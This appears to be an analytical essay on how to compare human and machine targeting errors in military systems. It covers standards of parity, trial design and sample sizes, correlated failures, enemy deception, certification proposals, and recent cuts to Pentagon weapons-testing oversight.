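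This is the most useful proposal in the debate, and it answers Bo's complaint about treating people and machines as rivals. It also has a consequence that manufacturers may not like, because a weapon that passes its tests with expert crews may still be unsafe for general use. Suppose that expert crews strike the wrong target in 2% of attacks with a new autonomous weapon and ordinary crews do so in 8%, while both would be wrong in 5% of attacks with the old weapon. If experts make 30% of the attacks, the overall error rate with the new weapon is

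0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.2%.

The new weapon is much better than the old one when experts use it, but giving it to everyone would increase the number of wrongful attacks.

Wood's approach risks letting a manufacturer blame the crew for every failure by calling it misuse. Designers know that soldiers will be tired, hurried and sometimes poorly trained, so a state should test the weapon with crews in that condition. If ordinary crews predictably misuse it, the weapon is unsuitable for them, and the designer shares the responsibility.

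### Three possible standards

A state could require a machine to be as good as the average person, as good as the best-trained person, or as good as possible. The differences are clearest with a system that halves civilian deaths but kills different people.

Suppose that human crews, making the same attacks each year, mistakenly kill 80 civilians near the front and 20 in villages behind it. A new system would kill 15 near the front and 35 in the villages, perhaps because its developers had few pictures of farm vehicles. If every human crew were as good as the best, they would kill 40 in total. These numbers are invented.

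| | Deaths near the front | Deaths in the villages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews as they are | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human crews if all matched the best | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| The system everywhere | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| The system near the front, present crews in the villages | 15 | 20 | 35 |

The system causes far fewer total deaths than the average person. But a standard based on total deaths would also approve a system that killed 99 people, even if its developers could have fixed it cheaply. It also ignores the 15 additional deaths in the villages. Heller's version of parity avoids the second problem because it compares people and machines separately in each situation. He would allow the system near the front and forbid it in the villages.

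The system fails if the standard is the best-trained crews, because it causes 50 deaths and they cause 40. Whether a state should reject it for that reason depends on whether it has enough of those crews. If only one crew in ten is that good, rejecting the system means keeping the present crews, who cause 100 deaths. The standard makes more sense for work that a few experts can do themselves, such as planning a small number of strikes on carefully chosen targets.

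A state that asks what is achievable has to look for better options than using the system everywhere or nowhere. Using it only near the front would reduce the total to 35 without putting anyone at greater risk than before. If there were enough of the best crews to cover the villages, the total would fall to 23. Retraining the system on farm vehicles might reduce it further.

The weakness of this standard is that people can argue endlessly about what is achievable. Manufacturers will tend to say that nothing more is possible, and opponents can always think of another test. Meanwhile, if a state keeps its present crews everywhere while it spends a year perfecting the system, 65 people will die whom the limited version would have saved. Someone independent of the manufacturer therefore has to judge which improvements are worth waiting for, and approve limited use in the meantime where the system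 already does better than the crews.

Despite this weakness, achievability is the best of the three standards. It resembles the legal duty to take feasible precautions, and it can apply equally to people and machines. In practice it may be stricter for machines, because engineers can often correct a software fault more easily than officers can train away fear or fatigue. It is stricter for people when training them is an easier way to save lives than improving the machine.

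The hardest case is when the fighting moves so quickly between the front and the villages that the state has to use the system in both places or in neither. Using it saves 50 lives overall, but 15 more people die in the villages than before. If 100,000 people live in each area, a villager's risk of being killed rises from 20 to 35 in 100,000, while the risk near the front falls from 80 to 15. The villagers have a real complaint, but the people near the front would have a stronger one if the state refused to use the system. In this case the state should probably use it and treat correcting the errors in the villages as urgent.

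The answer might change if the additional victims belonged to a group that was already in greater danger. Bo cites research showing that three facial recognition programs were less accurate for women than for men, and generally less accurate for people with darker skin. A targeting system with a similar fault could halve total deaths while putting a minority in much more danger. A state that recorded only the total would approve the system without noticing the harm to that minority, so any test of parity has to count errors separately for the groups the system might treat differently.

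## How could human and machine error be compared fairly?

A state can hold people and machines to a common standard only if it measures both in the same way. The best-known public comparison, in which soldiers and Project Maven looked for tanks, gave no figures for false positives and didn't make clear whether both worked from the same images. No better comparison appears to be public, although researchers in medicine and psychology have long used most of the methods needed to make one.

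### A sound trial

Suppose an army wants to know whether software should help its analysts find military vehicles in drone video. Testers need cases whose answers they know independently, and the safest way to get them is to film vehicles they have placed themselves. Asking experienced analysts to label old video is cheaper, but the trial would measure agreement with those analysts. If they are wrong about 5% of the vehicles, a perfect system would score only 95%, and a system that had learned their errors could score higher. People outside the project should keep the test images, because a developer who has seen them can tune the software to pass.

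The testers then compare analysts alone, software alone, and analysts using the software. All three get the same images, background information and time limit. Analysts may remember a case they have already seen, so no analyst should judge the same case both with and without the software.

Testers can't calculate how accurate analysts and software will be together from how accurate each is alone, because the combined result depends on how many cases both get wrong and on how often the analysts change their answers after seeing the software's. Testing pairs of analysts who check each other would also be useful, since some of the benefit of adding software may come from having a second opinion.

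Testers have to report both false positives and misses, because people may do better on one and software on the other. If the analysts wrongly flag 4% of civilian vehicles as military and miss 15% of military ones, while the software flags 2% and misses 25%, neither is clearly better. Testers can lower the software's decision threshold until it also misses 15%, then count its false positives again. If it now flags 6% of civilian vehicles, the analysts are better at that miss rate. Testers should also count the cases that each side declines to judge, because software that declines every hard case will look accurate by judging only the easier ones.

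Showing military vehicles in half of the trial's images would save time but could understate how often analysts miss them when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Software with a fixed threshold gives an image the same score however rare the targets are.

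A similar problem affects people who check a machine. In *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. A reviewer who sees a software error every few minutes in a trial will probably stay more alert than one who has not seen an error for a week. At least part of the trial should therefore last for full shifts, with targets and software errors as rare as in service.

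To compare how well people and software recognise vehicles, testers should give both the same images. But in the field, an analyst can also call a local unit or request another drone pass. To compare whole decisions, testers should let both people and software request more information, and include the time this takes in the results.

### How many cases are enough?

If a system's true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving

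(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 error-free cases, the upper bound is about 1%. Showing that a system errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 error-free cases, or about 4,700 if one error turns up.

Testers have to set the number of cases and the pass mark before the test begins. A system that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error. If its manufacturer can retake the test with new cases after each failure, the system has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

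Each kind of error needs its own cases. A result from 3,000 civilian vehicles limits the false-positive rate but reveals nothing about missed targets.

The cases must also be independent. If testers take 3,000 images from 30 flights, the 100 images from each flight share the same weather and camera angle and perhaps many of the same vehicles. If the software tends to get all the images from a flight right or all wrong, the trial is more like 30 cases than 3,000, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 0.1%. Similarly, testers learn little about how much analysts differ from one another by collecting 3,000 answers from only ten of them.

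Comparing two low error rates takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% and 2%, testers need about 1,100 cases each for the people and the software, by the usual formula. For rates of 0.4% and 0.2%, they need about 11,700 each. They can reduce these numbers by having the people and the software judge the same cases. Software can process 11,700 images quickly, but people who spend a minute on each would need 195 hours. Measuring the human error rate is likely to be the slowest part of the trial, so an army in a hurry will be tempted to leave it out.

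However large the trial, its result holds only for similar conditions.

### Error rates and the number of decisions

A force that makes 50 strikes a day with a 2% error rate makes one wrongful strike a day. If software lets it make 1,000 strikes a day and halves the error rate to 1%, it makes ten wrongful strikes a day. To stay at one, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1%. Testers would need about 3,000 error-free cases, equal to three days of strikes, to show that it had.

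The larger campaign also makes 990 correct strikes a day, compared with 49 before. Of the 950 extra strikes, nine are wrongful, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the other 941 achieve. They may achieve less on average than the original 50, because planners usually attack the most important targets first. The extra strikes may also have a higher error rate if the evidence is thinner or reviewers have less time.

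Testers should therefore report both the error rate and the number of wrongful strikes expected at the planned pace. A commander may accept a 1% error rate but object to 300 wrongful strikes a month.

### When errors come together

Even the expected number of errors can fail to reveal the most dangerous kind of failure, in which many decisions go wrong at once. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and is wrong 1% of the time on average. Its errors may be independent, at about 10 a day, or they may all come from a shared fault, such as a bad update, that makes every decision wrong on one day in 100.

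| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors a day | 10 | 10 |
| Errors on a typical day | About 10 | 0 |
| Chance of 100 or more errors in a day | Practically none | 1% |
| Chance of at least one such day in 100 days | Practically none | 63% |

Real systems fall between these extremes. If *N* is the number of decisions and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, the standard deviation of the daily total, a measure of how far it usually strays from the average, is

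√[*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)].

With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the average number of errors is 10, and the standard deviation is about 3 if the errors are independent. A correlation of only 0.05 between errors raises the standard deviation to about 22 and leaves the average unchanged.

Shared errors are also hard to find in a trial. In the extreme example, a one-day test has a 99% chance of falling on a good day, and testers who then saw 3,000 error-free cases would wrongly conclude that the error rate was below 0.1%. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 300 separate days to show that the fault occurs on fewer than 1% of days. Few armies will wait that long. Testers can shorten the trial by varying possible triggers, such as weather, software versions and data sources, but only those they have thought of.

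The same calculation applies to people who rely on a common source, such as a single target database.

### How deception changes the comparison

Suppose that a machine errs on 3% of clean cases and 60% of falsified ones, while a person errs on 8% and 25%. These figures are invented. If *f* is the share of cases that the enemy has falsified, the overall error rates are

machine: 3% × (1 − *f*) + 60% × *f* = 3% + 57% × *f*

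person: 8% × (1 − *f*) + 25% × *f* = 8% + 17% × *f*

The two are equal when 40% × *f* = 5%, so when *f* is 12.5%. The machine does better than the person only when *f* is below that share.

| Share of cases falsified | Machine's error rate | Person's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| 12.5% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 25% | 17.3% | 12.3% |

An army might find that the enemy falsified 5% of cases in recent fighting (*f* = 5%) and choose the machine on that basis. But once the enemy realises that a machine is making the decisions, it has more to gain from falsifying cases. If it raises *f* to 25%, the machine will be the worse option, even though the army's measurement was correct.

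The 60% figure may also be too low, because it is an average over the tricks the testers tried. If one of those tricks fools the machine 95% of the time, the enemy has good reason to choose it. If the enemy uses only that trick, the break-even share falls to about 6.7%, assuming the trick fools people no more often than the others do.

An enemy can do a lot of damage by falsifying only a few cases. Suppose it disguises only its ten most valuable rocket launchers among 1,000 objects. The machine's overall error rate is 3.6% and the person's is 8.2%, so the machine still looks much better. But the machine misses six of the ten launchers, while the person misses two or three.

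Judging each option by its worst case would be too cautious. Here it would mean always choosing the person, but decoys cost money and take time to place, and an enemy can't falsify everything. If intelligence suggests that the enemy could falsify at most 3% of cases, and that the errors would be about equally serious, the machine is still the better choice. The army should report clean and falsified cases separately, test with the most damaging trick its own testers can find, and repeat the test as the enemy learns.

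### People and machines shown the same altered images

Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments that resemble part of this test, but with everyday objects instead of military targets. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, altered photographs in twelve ways, such as adding noise or reducing contrast, and showed them to people and to three well-known image classifiers. People coped better than the classifiers with nearly all the changes. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but remained poor at others. In some cases, training on one type of visual noise did not help with another type that people see as quite similar.

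Those classifiers are now old. In a larger comparison, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues found that the best models outperformed people on most of their sets of altered images, at least when people saw each image only briefly. People and models still tended to err on different images, which helps teams that combine them. But most models tended to make the same errors. An army that buys models from three companies may therefore get much less protection from shared errors than it expects.

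Changes designed to cause errors are harder to withstand than random noise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead image classifiers, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People also made more errors on these pictures, and the alterations had less effect when the researchers turned them upside down before adding them. People therefore share some of this weakness, which may matter for reviewers who have only a moment to look. With more time, people can usually recognise such pictures easily.

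These experiments suggest that machines can do very well on familiar alterations and badly on new ones, but they cannot provide real values for the 60% and 25% in the example. Most of the alterations they used were random or designed to fool machines. A fair military trial would test both people and software on some tricks designed to fool software and others designed to fool people, such as a forged report that confirms what an analyst already suspects. Otherwise, the side whose weaknesses the testers ignored will seem harder to deceive than it is.

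### Cummings's proposal for certification

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that states concentrate on "meaningful human certification" instead of trying to keep a person in control up to the moment of impact. Like Santoro, she thinks people under time pressure make poor last-minute checks. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

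Cummings wants certification at two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies under what conditions. At the design layer, the maker and the military service have to prove that the weapon can find and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. For moving or unexpected targets, she requires it to be "significantly better". She considers a Tomahawk missile good enough for fixed, well-mapped targets. If a weapon could also meet the standard for moving targets, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it.

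The division into layers shows where an error came from. At Minab, for example, the Tomahawks would have passed at the design layer, but the certification of the target had failed. Cummings recognises that errors occur in target certification and cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but she demands rigorous testing mainly of the weapon. The target selection process needs its own test. Examiners could, for example, secretly place outdated entries in a practice target list and count how many the staff catch.

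Her standard also requires a human baseline, so it has the same problem as Heller's version of parity. She acknowledged that engineers could not predict when an image classifier would misidentify something. In 2019 she judged computer vision far too unreliable for moving targets. That may no longer be true for every task, but her standard doesn't depend on it.

A certificate should name the software version and the conditions it covers, and it should lapse when either changes. Software is easy to retest once a set of test cases exists, but developers who see the results each time will gradually tune it to pass those cases, so the examiners have to keep adding new ones.

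Cummings would also end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Liability would give them a strong reason to look for faults before selling a weapon. It might also make them reluctant to share test failures, and it would be unfair if a military used the weapon outside its certified conditions. A sensible compromise would be to hold them liable for faults they hid or should have found.

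### Pfaff's measures of fit

Certification works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an object is a tank. Pfaff points out that people can check a classifier's output against the sensor data, but cannot know in advance whether a battle plan written by AI will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed.

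He therefore proposes judging how well the whole system of people, software and data fits its environment. He suggests 13 measures in three groups. Representational measures cover how accurately and clearly the system shows the battlefield, including its own uncertainty. Inferential measures cover how plausible and consistent its explanations are. Output and adaptability measures cover the quality of the decisions it supports and how well it learns from their results.

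This list is a better guide than accuracy alone, and assessing people and software together avoids treating them as rivals. But Pfaff sets no pass marks, and several of the measures depend on scores from staff, who may rate an explanation highly because it matches what they already believe. Pfaff sees the same danger in trust based on experience.

The most exact measure he suggests, the F1 score for detecting anomalies, has a different weakness. It combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found):

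F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The surveillance system in the vehicle example finds 90 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flags 495 civilian ones, so its F1 score is 0.26. A system that found only 15 military vehicles and wrongly flagged two civilian ones would also score 0.26, although a commander planning strikes would have good reason to care about the difference.

Plans and predictions are also easier to compare than Pfaff suggests. Officers could judge plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and testers could run both kinds in exercises against the same opponent. Many predictions can be checked later. If an analyst and a system each give a probability that an enemy battery will move within 24 hours, the battery's position the next day will usually show whether it moved. Testers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between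 the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the battery moved and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so if the battery moved, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and one of 40% scores 0.36. After a few hundred such forecasts, the average scores would give a reasonable comparison. Predictions about an enemy's intentions are harder to score, because testers may never learn what the enemy intended.

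### Who would run the tests in the United States?

In February 2025, the Pentagon published a guidebook on testing AI systems, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*. The office responsible for such testing acknowledges on a web page titled *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools are "still emerging". Another office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently checks weapons before they reach the troops.

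In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists 45 posts by January 2026 in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table implies a starting figure of 89, but on either count the office lost about half its posts or more, even after the partial recovery.

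DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and false signals, so the office may be losing skills it needs to test how easily an enemy can deceive a weapon.

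Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track projects for new weapons. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and later said of his wider reforms, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But a fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk once the weapon enters service, and in a targeting system it can cause a wrongful strike.

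Slow testing is a problem, but the military can speed it up without testing less. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes a review in which GAO recommended involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly during development and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

Outsiders can also see fewer of the results than before. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. POGO, a campaign group, found the files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August, but the links to them were gone. The law requires the office to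 publish the reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

Security is a reasonable ground for withholding some test details, such as which decoys work, because they would help an enemy. It is a much weaker reason for hiding how many cases testers used, whether they measured a human baseline, or whether a system passed.

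Another GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. That may be a good sign, because a team that looks for risks will usually find some. More worrying, four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

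The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help such teams, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

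The uncertainty about monitoring is serious because a force that stops counting errors may not notice when its trial results no longer apply.
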